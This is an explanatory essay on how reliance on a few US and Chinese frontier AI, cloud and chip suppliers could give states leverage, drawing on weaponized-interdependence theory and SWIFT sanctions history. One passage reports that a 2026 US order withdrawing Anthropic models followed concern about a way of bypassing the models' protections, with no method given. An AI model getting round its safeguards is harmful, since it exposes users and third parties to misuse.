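# Dependence on a few frontier AI providers as a source of geopolitical leverage

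## When dependence gives one state power over another

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and companies in the United States and China make nearly all of them. Most other countries use these models over the internet, through services that the developers or their cloud partners run. Hospitals, ministries and businesses abroad therefore rely on firms that must obey a foreign government. Since June 2026, when a US order led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, politicians in Europe have asked how exposed this reliance leaves them. The worry is leverage, the ability to win concessions by threatening a loss that the other side cannot easily avoid. A state that can cut off access may not intend to coerce anyone, and if it does try, it may win no concessions.

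*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls countries that host frontier developers "producer states." A middle power has substantial resources or influence but no leading frontier developer. France counts as a middle power despite having Mistral, a Paris company whose models, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026), lag behind American ones. Britain also counts as one because Google DeepMind, although headquartered in London, has an American parent company.

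### The route of one question

GOV.UK Chat is the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, such as how to apply for a tax reference number. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a record that Britain's technology ministry published in October 2025, describes how the chatbot handles a question asked in the government's mobile app. Government software rejects the question if it detects a phone number, email address or card number. Otherwise, an Amazon model turns the question into a string of numbers, which the software matches against an index of about 100,000 government web pages. The software then sends the question and the best-matching passages to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the American company Anthropic. Claude drafts an answer, another check filters the draft for tone and quality, and the app displays the result with links to the source pages.

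Almost all of this runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the American company's cloud business. AWS hosts the government's own software, the database and the search index. It also hosts Claude, through a service called Bedrock, in its Ireland region. The record describes a small trial, but the government team confirmed in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) that the latest version still uses Bedrock and Claude. The chatbot has since opened to people who sign in to the app, which had 563,000 registered users at the time, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*.

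Claude's role in this chain is inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Training is the earlier, separate process that produces the model, and the British government takes no part in it. A cut-off stops inference immediately, while a country that lacks the means to train a model is harmed more slowly, because it can't make a replacement.

Several parties could stop the answer from arriving. The British government can switch off its own application. AWS can suspend the government's account, which would take down the database and the search index along with the model. Anthropic does not operate the machines, but it can withdraw its model from them. According to LBC, AWS said in June that Anthropic had asked it to revoke the two affected models for "all users in all regions". The chipmakers have less power, because chips already installed in an Irish data centre keep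 working after sales stop, so a ban on sales would first affect repairs and expansion. Ireland has authority over the building, and the US government has authority over both AWS and Anthropic, though it owns nothing in the chain.

Claude is a closed model, which means users can reach it only through a service run by its developer or a licensed cloud platform. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them without the developer's continuing consent. If the British government ran such a model on its own computers, the developer could refuse to supply the next version but could not stop the copy already in use.

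Hospitals may find it harder to trace which AI developers they depend on. NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Discharge Summary (AI Assisted DSUM) FDP product privacy notice* covers a tool that drafts the letters patients take home. The notice lists the British arm of Palantir, an American software company, as the contractor for the data platform but does not identify the AI model. A hospital manager would have to ask the contractor which developer could interrupt the drafting.

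### Hubs and the law that reaches them

Most writers now analyse this kind of dependence with a theory that predates the AI services themselves. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Farrell and Newman argued that states with authority over the hubs of economic networks can use them to coerce or spy on others. Scholars already recognised two economic sources of state power. A country with a large market can restrict entry to it, and a country that sells something another cannot get elsewhere can stop selling. Farrell and Newman added a third source, the shape of the network as a whole.

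A network consists of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. Farrell and Newman give several reasons why some nodes collect far more ties than others. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections. Many services also become more valuable to each user as others join, and operators save money by routing traffic through a few central points. Firms at the centre see more of the business and learn faster, which attracts still more partners. Once a hub exists, a rival with a better service still has to persuade many users to move together. Governments don't have to plan any of this. Companies build hubs for efficiency, and states later discover that they can use them as leverage.

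Farrell and Newman disagreed with the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected the imbalances in global networks to shrink as new connections filled the gaps. The internet was a hard test of Farrell and Newman's view because its engineers designed it so that no node would matter more than any other. Yet by the 2010s some 300 undersea cables carried 97 per cent of intercontinental traffic, and a few companies dominated the services that ran over them.

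A state can exploit a hub in two ways. It can deny others the use of the hub, which is called the chokepoint effect, or it can observe what passes through, which is called the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people can watch everyone else. Britain had both powers before the First World War. London's place at the centre of trade, finance and insurance let British military planners see where strategic goods were going, and Britain's near monopoly of communications infrastructure gave them a way to disrupt enemy economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication.

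A state with a hub on its territory can use it to watch other countries or cut them off only if it also has laws and agencies that can compel the hub's owners. Those laws and agencies differ from one field to another. In finance, the United States and its European allies could both watch and exclude others when they agreed, as the history of the bank messaging service SWIFT shows. On the internet, US agencies had the legal power to make technology companies hand over records about foreigners, and they used it heavily after the attacks of September 2001. They had no comparable power to make those companies cut other countries off, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests better.

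GOV.UK Chat's suppliers divide the two effects between them in a similar way. The Cabinet Office's *Assist*, the official record of another British government tool that runs an Anthropic model on Bedrock, states that the model's developer never receives the tool's data because AWS keeps the model in a separate account. Anthropic can withdraw the model but therefore cannot read its traffic. The data stay with AWS, and *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) points out that US law can give American authorities access to data that American companies hold abroad. For a British ministry, the panopticon effect would therefore operate mainly through the cloud company.

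Lehdonvirta and his co-authors also update the theory in two ways. Following the political scientist Lars Gjesvik, they count firms as well as places as hubs. Amazon's data centres, for example, are spread around the world, but the company is under US jurisdiction. They also argue that third countries have some choice when a network has both American and Chinese hubs. Their census of the six largest American and Chinese cloud companies in October 2023 found that countries with a history of conflict with one of the two powers were much less likely to host that power's data centres, even after accounting for the effect of conflict on trade. They interpret this as evidence that governments consider security when choosing suppliers. The findings are correlations about the location of data centres, so they cannot show how freely a government could change its AI model.

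Woodward and Rogoyski think the theory fits frontier AI closely, though they note that the hub is now a handful of products and the clouds that serve them. One part of the mechanism looks weaker. A bank needs the messaging system that other banks use, whereas a ministry gains rather little from using the same model as another ministry and can change supplier without waiting for anyone else. GOV.UK Chat has already changed supplier. Civil Service World reports that it began on the technology behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude. The move would protect the service in a quarrel with OpenAI, but not in one with the US government, which has authority over both companies.

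### Who loses more from a break

Hubs explain how a state can cut others off, but not how much the cut-off would hurt or whom. The economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 book, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, is more useful for that. Eichengreen, an economic historian, recalls that the book went almost unnoticed when it was published and has lately become a founding text for the study of how states use trade as a weapon. Its central idea is that a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself, which Hirschman called the influence effect. The state's power comes from this difference in harm. If both sides would lose heavily, each can threaten the other and neither has much of an advantage.

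Rwanda is an extreme example. Under an agreement Anthropic announced in February 2026, the Rwandan government is to use Claude in health, education and public administration. If the arrangement ended, Rwandan ministries would have to rebuild whatever they ran on it, while the American economy would barely be affected. A break with the whole European Union would hurt the United States more, since American companies would lose a large market and European governments would have a reason to pay for a competitor.

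The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang have tried to measure how much power trade dependence gives one country over another. They compare how heavily each of two countries depends on imports from the other, giving more weight to goods that buyers cannot easily get elsewhere. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports that they found China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less power than the size of its economy would suggest. The finding concerns trade in general and may not carry over to AI, but it suggests that the size of a country's economy is not enough to judge its power over others.

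### Four conditions for leverage

Put together, the two theories imply that a producer state has leverage over another country's use of AI only when four things are true.

1. Supply is concentrated. If many independent suppliers in many countries offer an equivalent service, no government controls enough of it to matter. Farrell and Newman give oil as an example of a market too diversified to have a single point of control.

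2. The state can command the supplier. It needs legal authority over the company and an agency able to use it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the US government's authority for the June order plausible, though he found the facts murky.

3. The user has no quick substitute. "Quick" depends on the task. If GOV.UK Chat went dark, people would go back to searching the government's website, which the technology ministry lists as the existing alternative. If the drafting tool for discharge letters failed, doctors would write the letters themselves and lose time. A team using a frontier model to find flaws in a power company's software before attackers do might have nothing comparable to turn to.

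4. The target believes that conceding will avert the loss. A threat works only by offering a way out.

The last of these is easy to neglect, and a little arithmetic shows why it matters. Let *L* be what a cut-off would cost the target and *k* the cost of giving in. Let *p* be the chance of a cut-off if the target refuses and *q* the chance if it concedes. Giving in pays only when

*k* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

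Suppose a cut-off would do the target 100 units of harm, conceding would do 20, and refusing carries a 50% chance of losing access. If conceding reduces that chance to 10%, it lowers the expected harm from a cut-off by 40, so the target has reason to concede. If conceding reduces the chance only to 40%, because the producer state acts unpredictably or may make a new demand, it lowers the expected harm by 10, so the target should refuse, even though a cut-off would be just as harmful. Real governments also care about their reputation and about inviting further threats, which makes them less willing to concede than this calculation implies.

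Market share does not establish any of the four conditions. It is an incomplete measure even of concentration, because it covers only current sales and leaves out rivals that could soon take over the work. A company with most of the sales may be based in a country whose government has no legal power to direct its exports. Its customers may be able to switch quickly, or may use the product for something they can do without. Sales figures also don't show whether a foreign ministry believes a promise. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes weaponized interdependence as the use of a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A state with such an advantage can still fail to get what it asks for.

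### Outage, restriction and coercion

A loss of service looks the same to users whatever its cause, but what their government can do about it depends on the cause. On 7 December 2021 an accidental fault at one AWS data centre in Virginia stopped banking apps, warehouses and robot vacuum cleaners across the eastern United States. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors use the episode to suggest what a deliberate denial of cloud services might do. This was a commercial outage, which no government had ordered and engineers could end. A loss of service caused by a developer's financial failure would also be commercial. Woodward and Rogoyski consider that risk real because the industry's borrowing far exceeds its earnings.

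In a security restriction, a government limits access to a model because it fears what some users could do with it. The June order fits this description best. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) attributed the order to official concern about a way of bypassing the model's protections. That concern is about a product and involves no demand on a foreign state. Woodward and Rogoyski call the order the closing of a chokepoint, which fairly describes its effect. But they also discuss it as coercion, which their own account of what prompted it does not support.

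Coercion requires a demand. A government that tells another to drop a tax on American technology companies or lose access to American models is coercing it, whether or not the target complies. A restriction that began as a security measure becomes a bargaining tool once officials start trading exemptions for favours. A practical test is what would restore the service. An outage ends with a repair, a security restriction ends with a fix or safeguard that satisfies the government that imposed it, and coercion ends when the target changes its policy.

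States do not always wait to be denied a service before they build a replacement. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and attribute these efforts to the mere possibility of denial, which probably understates the role of industrial ambition and military planning. Still, European governments paid for a replacement even though they were allies of the United States. Each replacement weakens any later American threat to deny GPS.

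## How concentrated frontier models, cloud platforms and chips are

Concentration is the easiest of the four conditions for leverage to measure, because companies report sales and researchers count models and chips. A service such as GOV.UK Chat needs a model, a cloud platform to run it on, and chips in the cloud company's data centres. A government that fears a cut-off needs to know who the main suppliers of each are, which state they answer to, and how long replacing them would take.

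### Frontier developers

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest closed models. According to Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open-weight models, there are only four substantive providers of closed ones. China's leading developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, have released many of their models with open weights. Sales are a poor measure of their importance because people who download a model may pay its developer nothing, but counts of models are a rough alternative. Stanford University's AI Index lists 50 notable models from American companies in 2025 and 30 from China, according to The Next Web (2026). China's total had doubled in a year.

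"Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, attributes "virtually all" of the world's top-ranked models to American and Chinese companies and places 90% of the computing power for frontier AI in those two countries. The ranking is from the end of July 2026 and comes from LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Such votes reward answers that people like, which may not be what matters to an engineer checking a power company's software for flaws.

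CNAS uses both figures to introduce its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), but neither comes from the index itself. The index lists projects through which governments try to build their own AI capacity, and it leaves out the United States and China. To be included, a project needs evidence of government support and an explicit national purpose. Where the budget is public, the project also needs at least $2 million of public money for computing infrastructure, or $250,000 for models and data. The index excludes contracts that merely buy access to a commercial model, so GOV.UK Chat would not qualify.

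The list had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Because the thresholds for inclusion are so low, the number of projects is better evidence of how many governments are worried than of what they have built. The ten largest spenders account for about 90% of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. American companies take part in roughly half of the infrastructure and model projects.

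A middle power that already has chips and engineers can train a large model fairly quickly. South Korea's SK Telecom did the main training of its A.X K1 model in about 73 days of a four-month project, using up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. Matching the frontier is much harder. CNAS found that all the national models built from scratch lag far behind. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. No middle power has yet caught up, so any estimate of how long it would take is a guess.

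### How far open-weight models trail

A government that loses access to a closed model can download an open-weight model at once instead of waiting for a national developer, but it gives up some capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this gap in days. He takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

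On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. A government that relies on open-weight models but refuses to run Chinese ones is therefore about six months behind the frontier instead of three.

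The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. The lag is therefore smallest on release day, and developers prefer to quote that figure. The release-day lag has not narrowed steadily either. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and 95 days for Kimi K3 in 2026. Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

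Claude Fable 5 is one of the models that Anthropic withdrew in June. By early November at the latest, anyone could download a model that scored higher on this index. Users cut off for half a year would therefore have lost their lead over everyone else, but they would not have stayed below their previous level permanently. However, the index averages many skills, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the open-weight models had caught up in finding software flaws.

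Other tests show longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The average gap was eight points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* separates 17 benchmarks into nine with public questions and eight with private ones. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

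The most likely reason is that public test questions end up in training data and developers tune their models to the tests customers check. A ministry's own files and unusual requests are more like a private test, so the longer lag is probably the safer assumption for planning. That analysis dates from the spring, and nobody has published the same comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

How much any lag matters depends on the job. GOV.UK Chat drafts short answers from passages that the software has already found, and a model from early 2026 can do that about as well as one from December. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes companies paying for frontier models to handle long and complex tasks while running cheap open-weight models for routine ones. A weaker model can even do better on a narrow task. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained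 from scratch, and found that it translated confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout. In cyber defence, lag matters relative to the attacker, so a power company whose tools are three months old is exposed if the attackers' tools are newer.

### Cloud platforms, counted by firm and by country

Economists usually summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. Albert Hirschman devised a version of it for the same 1945 book in which he explained how states gain power from trade. The HHI is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares:

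HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring the market shares gives extra weight to large suppliers. Four firms with 25% each score 4 × 625 = 2,500. If one of the four has 70% and the others 10% each, the score rises to 4,900 + 300 = 5,200. The US merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

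If three of the four equal firms have their headquarters in the same country, the shares by country are 75% and 25%, and the index is 5,625 + 625 = 6,250. Customers still have four firms to choose from, but one government has authority over three-quarters of the supply. Grouping firms by country can only raise the index, because the square of a sum of shares is larger than the sum of their squares.

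Both counts can be applied to the cloud market. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Synergy Research Group's estimates of each company's share of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | Home country | Share (%) | Contribution to HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | United States | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | United States | 19 | 361 |
| Google | United States | 16 | 256 |
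| Oracle | United States | 4 | 16 |
| Alibaba | China | 4 | 16 |
| SpaceX/xAI | United States | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave, Salesforce | United States | 2 each | 12 |
| Akamai, Databricks, IBM, OpenAI, Snowflake | United States | about 1 each | 5 |
| Baidu, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom, Huawei, Tencent | China | about 1 each | 6 |
| SAP | Germany | about 1 | 1 |

The contributions add up to 1,358. The companies too small to list hold the remaining 10% or so and would add ten points at most. By the American guidelines, this is not a highly concentrated market. When the shares are grouped by country, however, the listed American companies have 79%, the Chinese ones 10% and Germany's SAP 1%, which gives an index of 6,342. If all the unlisted companies were American, the index would be about 8,000.

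Competition between the American cloud companies has not spread the cloud market across countries. Between 2025 and 2026, AWS lost three percentage points of market share and Microsoft lost one, while Google gained three and Oracle gained one. The four companies' combined share stayed at 65%.

The country index assumes that a government can command every company headquartered on its territory, but whether it can depends on the law. The index also assigns each company to one country, although Ireland has some authority over an Amazon data centre in Ireland. Synergy's estimates cover ordinary storage and web hosting as well as AI, and they describe a world market that includes buyers in the United States and China. A British or Kenyan ministry may therefore have more or fewer realistic choices than the table suggests.

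Changing cloud platforms takes longer than changing models. Moving everything GOV.UK Chat keeps on AWS would probably take months, and the same team would have to keep the service running during the move.

### Who has the computing power

The 90% figure that CNAS quotes comes from Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters, published in June 2025. This sample covers only about 10–20% of the world's cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, an anonymous website that reuses the data.

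A newer estimate is somewhat lower. Between 2022 and June 2026, the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity, China 10%, and all other countries together 18%, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Vashistha's *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) and summarised in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). These figures cover only added capacity, but they are close to the shares of all capacity in use, because Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which leaves older capacity as a very small part of the total. The United States and China therefore probably host between 80% and 90% of the total, with the American share about seven times the Chinese share.

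Counting by location adds an American company's data centre in Dublin to Ireland's share, even though US law reaches its owner. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of the 18% located outside the United States and China must belong to them, so the share beyond the reach of both governments is smaller than 18%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. They rent them, so a developer can itself lose access if a cloud company withdraws.

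The pace of growth makes it hard for a latecomer to gain ground. A country with 1% of the world's capacity that built nothing for two years would end up with about 0.1%. To keep its 1% over that period, it would have to multiply its stock of chips elevenfold. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), American projects also move faster than those in most other countries, although local opposition and shortages of grid capacity are starting to slow them.

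Governments and companies have announced very large data centres outside the United States, China and Europe, including five gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and about as much in India. Even so, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that countries outside those three regions will have only around 11% of the world's computing capacity by the end of the decade.

### Chips and the machines that make them

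Accelerators are the chips that carry out AI models' calculations, many at a time. Nvidia, another American company, has over 80% of the market, according to *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a research note from the bank MUFG. That share alone puts the HHI above 6,400, so accelerators are concentrated by firm as well as by country.

Nvidia's main rivals outside China, AMD, Amazon and Google, are also American, so their chips also fall under US jurisdiction. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025 because of the chips it designs for itself. In early 2026, Epoch AI reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, after tighter US controls interrupted Nvidia's official exports. The comparison uses the chips' rated speed, which may overstate Huawei's position.

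Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the Sovereign AI Index, which weakens the case for national data centres as a middle power's route to independence. CNAS concludes that a country that builds such a centre to escape American clouds replaces one American supplier with another. Doing so still has some value, because a ban on sales would not stop chips already installed from working. A country that wanted a different chip designer would need several years to develop a competitive accelerator and would then have to find a manufacturer.

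That manufacturer would almost certainly be TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design their accelerators but do not make them, and TSMC produces nearly all of the most advanced ones. Its main rivals outside China are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Rapidus, which the Japanese government backs, aims to start mass-producing leading-edge chips around 2027. Replacing capacity is slow even for TSMC, which announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, with a process that was already older than its best in Taiwan.

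TSMC depends in turn on the Dutch company ASML for lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML is the only company that sells machines that use it, so this market has an HHI of 10,000. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with the machines only around 2019. A competitor could learn from ASML's work, but it would still need many specialised suppliers of mirrors, lasers and other parts.

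Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. If Korean supplies stopped, Micron could not fill the gap for years, because it would have to build and equip new factories.

The United States therefore has authority over the companies that design accelerators and run the clouds, but it relies on Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to produce the hardware. Rhodium Group likewise argues that American dominance in AI chips depends on foreign manufacturers and on equipment and materials that sometimes have a single supplier in Asia or Europe. Rhodium considers China the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency, partly because it also controls many of the critical minerals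 that others need. For now, Chinese developers complain that they have too few chips, and some rent computing power abroad.

Timing would weaken any attempt by the Netherlands or South Korea to use its position as leverage. If ASML stopped deliveries, TSMC could keep making chips with its existing machines, and American data centres could keep running their existing chips, so the shortage would build up over months and years. A Dutch ministry that lost access to its American model would notice the same day.

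## What SWIFT and dollar clearing show

Concentrated supply gives a state something to withhold, but withholding it may not win concessions. Banking has the longest modern record of states trying to do this. SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries messages between banks, and dollar clearing, most of which happens in New York, moves the money. Different governments have authority over the two systems.

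### A payment from Karachi to Mombasa

Suppose a tea importer in Karachi owes an exporter in Mombasa $200,000. Neither company is American, but they have agreed to trade in dollars. The importer's bank has no direct access to the American payment system, so it keeps a dollar account at a New York bank, known as its correspondent.

The Karachi bank sends its correspondent a SWIFT message giving the amount, the payer and the account that should receive the money. The correspondent checks the names against the US sanctions list and takes $200,000 out of the Karachi bank's account. It sends the money to a second New York bank, where the exporter's bank in Mombasa has a dollar account, so the dollars never leave the United States. The second bank adds the money to that account and notifies the Mombasa bank, which credits the exporter.

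Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada (2023) describe this arrangement in detail in *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*, and stress that SWIFT never holds any of the money. The two New York banks settle with each other through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, or through a private system called CHIPS. Schenk (2026), in *The Dollar’s Dominance*, traces CHIPS to 1970, when the trade in dollars held in London had outgrown what New York's banks could process. The Clearing House, which runs CHIPS, reports that the system now has 42 participants and handled an average of $2.01 trillion a day in 2025. Members need far less cash to settle large volumes than if they paid each sum in full, which gives them a reason to stay.

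| Step | Who carries it out | Government that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the importer's order | Bank in Karachi | Pakistan |
| Carry the message | SWIFT | Belgium and the EU by law, the United States by threatening SWIFT's directors and their banks |
| Move the dollars | Two banks in New York, using CHIPS or Fedwire | United States |
| Credit the exporter | Bank in Mombasa | Kenya |

The second and third steps fail in different ways. A bank that loses SWIFT can still send instructions by telephone or encrypted email, though more slowly and with more mistakes, but a bank that loses its New York correspondents has no dollars to move even if its messages get through. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was in that second position in the spring of 2022, because the United States had ordered American banks to close its accounts while the EU left it on SWIFT until June. In many cases, American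 banks must freeze a forbidden payment rather than return it, and the US Treasury then decides what happens to the money.

SWIFT says it has no authority to make sanctions decisions and follows EU law because it is a Belgian company. It has mostly acted this way. From 2004, human rights groups urged it to remove banks owned by Myanmar's military rulers, and SWIFT refused because no EU law restricted the banks' access.

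### Reading the messages

European banks helped found SWIFT partly to avoid depending on an American company. In 1973 Citibank was developing its own messaging system, which it later tried to force on the banks it worked with. Its rivals feared an American monopoly over financial information, and that year 239 banks from 15 countries set up SWIFT as a cooperative with headquarters near Brussels. In 1997 the European Commission decided that SWIFT had itself become a monopoly and made it admit more kinds of institution. Farrell and Newman point out that this made even more of the financial system dependent on SWIFT.

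American officials obtained SWIFT's data even though SWIFT was based in Belgium. An intergovernmental body that fights money laundering had asked for the records in 1992, but SWIFT had refused, saying it only carried messages, like a telephone company. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas. SWIFT kept a full copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia, where American law applied, and it complied. At first it handed over every message from a given period. Later subpoenas specified particular dates and countries.

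The programme stayed secret until American newspapers exposed it in 2006. Treasury officials said that CIA analysts searched less than 1% of the messages they received in 2007 and 2008, though the public cannot check the figure. In June 2007 the United States agreed with the EU to use the data only against terrorism, delete it after five years and let European officials monitor the searches.

SWIFT also reorganised its data centres so that traffic within Europe stayed in the Netherlands and Switzerland. A subpoena served in Virginia no longer reached those messages, so the United States had to negotiate for them. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner lobbied for continued access. The EU allowed it. Farrell and Newman conclude that most European governments quietly approved as long as the Americans shared what they found.

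This is the clearest case of the panopticon effect. The United States demanded nothing from the countries whose payments the analysts read, and those countries did not know they were exposed. The records helped investigators find the members and backers of terrorist networks, and the same kind of knowledge makes financial sanctions easier to target. Moving the data helped put it beyond American reach because SWIFT was a Belgian company. An American cloud company could not protect its records this way.

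### Why banks refuse legal business

Ordinary US sanctions apply to American citizens and companies, and to any payment that passes through the United States. Secondary sanctions penalize foreigners who deal with a sanctioned party, even outside American territory. For example, a German bank can finance a sale to Iran in euros without breaking German law or sending a payment through New York. The US government can still threaten to cut off the bank's American accounts unless it drops the Iranian customer, and almost any international bank would comply.

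The best-known penalty is the $8.9 billion that BNP Paribas agreed to pay for moving money through the American financial system for sanctioned customers. The US Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion* records that the French bank moved more than $8.8 billion this way between 2004 and 2012, including about $6.4 billion for Sudan, $1.7 billion for Cuba and $650 million for Iran. Because the dollars passed through New York, prosecutors could apply ordinary sanctions and did not need secondary ones, even for the Cuban transactions, though France had no embargo on Cuba.

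Correspondent banks in New York can screen only the names they see, and BNP Paribas hid the customers from them in two ways. For Sudan, it used what it called satellite banks, which held accounts with BNP Paribas and sent dollar payments on behalf of Sudanese banks. A compliance officer warned in August 2005 that nine Arab banks on the books of the Geneva subsidiary did nothing else. For Cuba, staff edited the payment messages. After American banks blocked several payments in 2006, BNP Paribas deleted the Cuban names and resent the money as a single sum.

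In 2014 BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and agreed to penalties of $8.97 billion. Of that, $8.83 billion was a forfeiture roughly equal to the full value of the payments, far more than the bank could have earned on them. It also had to part with 13 employees, including its group chief operating officer. New York's financial regulator barred the parts of the business most involved from clearing dollars through the New York branch for a year.

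A forfeiture on that scale can make even a small risk of breaking sanctions too large to accept. Suppose a bank earns $5 for every $1,000 it moves for customers in a high-risk country, and forfeits the whole $1,000 if prosecutors find that a payment broke sanctions. The business loses money once the chance of forfeiture exceeds one in 200, even without counting legal fees or lost access to dollars. Checking each customer thoroughly may cost more than the bank earns from them, in which case it is cheaper to refuse them all, including the many whose business is legal.

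According to Cipriani and colleagues, the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 22% between 2011 and 2019, although the value of cross-border payments kept growing. The number of country pairs with a direct correspondent link fell by a tenth, which left parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania with very few links. Sanctions explain only some of this decline. The economists put more weight on the cost of anti-money-laundering checks, which is hard to recover in small countries with few payments. Banks in the Pacific lost service because other banks closed accounts to protect themselves, not because officials in Washington had set out to isolate them.

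### Iran twice, then Russia

The campaign to remove Iran from SWIFT began outside government. In January 2012 an American advocacy group, United Against Nuclear Iran, accused SWIFT of helping to finance a nuclear weapons programme. In early February a US Senate committee approved language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. The EU, which was also worried about the programme, then prohibited companies from carrying financial messages for the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected those banks on 17 March, a step its chief executive called "extraordinary and unprecedented".

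Iran eventually met the demand to limit its nuclear programme. In July 2015 its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said that the lifting of sanctions would determine whether the negotiations succeeded. The two sides reached an agreement that month, and many of the disconnected banks were back on SWIFT in early 2016. This is the strongest case of a financial cut-off winning a concession. But an EU oil embargo and other sanctions hit Iran in the same years, so nobody can say how much the loss of SWIFT contributed. The United States and its partners also compromised by accepting that Iran would continue to enrich some uranium.

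In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement and began to restore American sanctions. This time the EU opposed them, and no European law required SWIFT to act. A memo from FDD (2018), a Washington think tank that favoured the sanctions, pointed out that an American law allowed the president to punish SWIFT's directors, or the banks they represented, while the network kept running. In November SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks. SWIFT calls the step "regrettable" and says it acted to protect the stability of the global financial system. The American threat is the more likely reason, since nothing else had changed for SWIFT that autumn.

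The United States had shown that it could close the chokepoint without its allies, but it won less than it had with them. Its demands were much broader than in 2012, including an end to all enrichment and the withdrawal of Iranian forces from Syria. Iran refused. It had little reason to think that a second concession would protect it, because it had lost access to the financial system after accepting limits on enrichment in 2015. From 2019 it exceeded those limits, and by early 2026 the two countries were at war.

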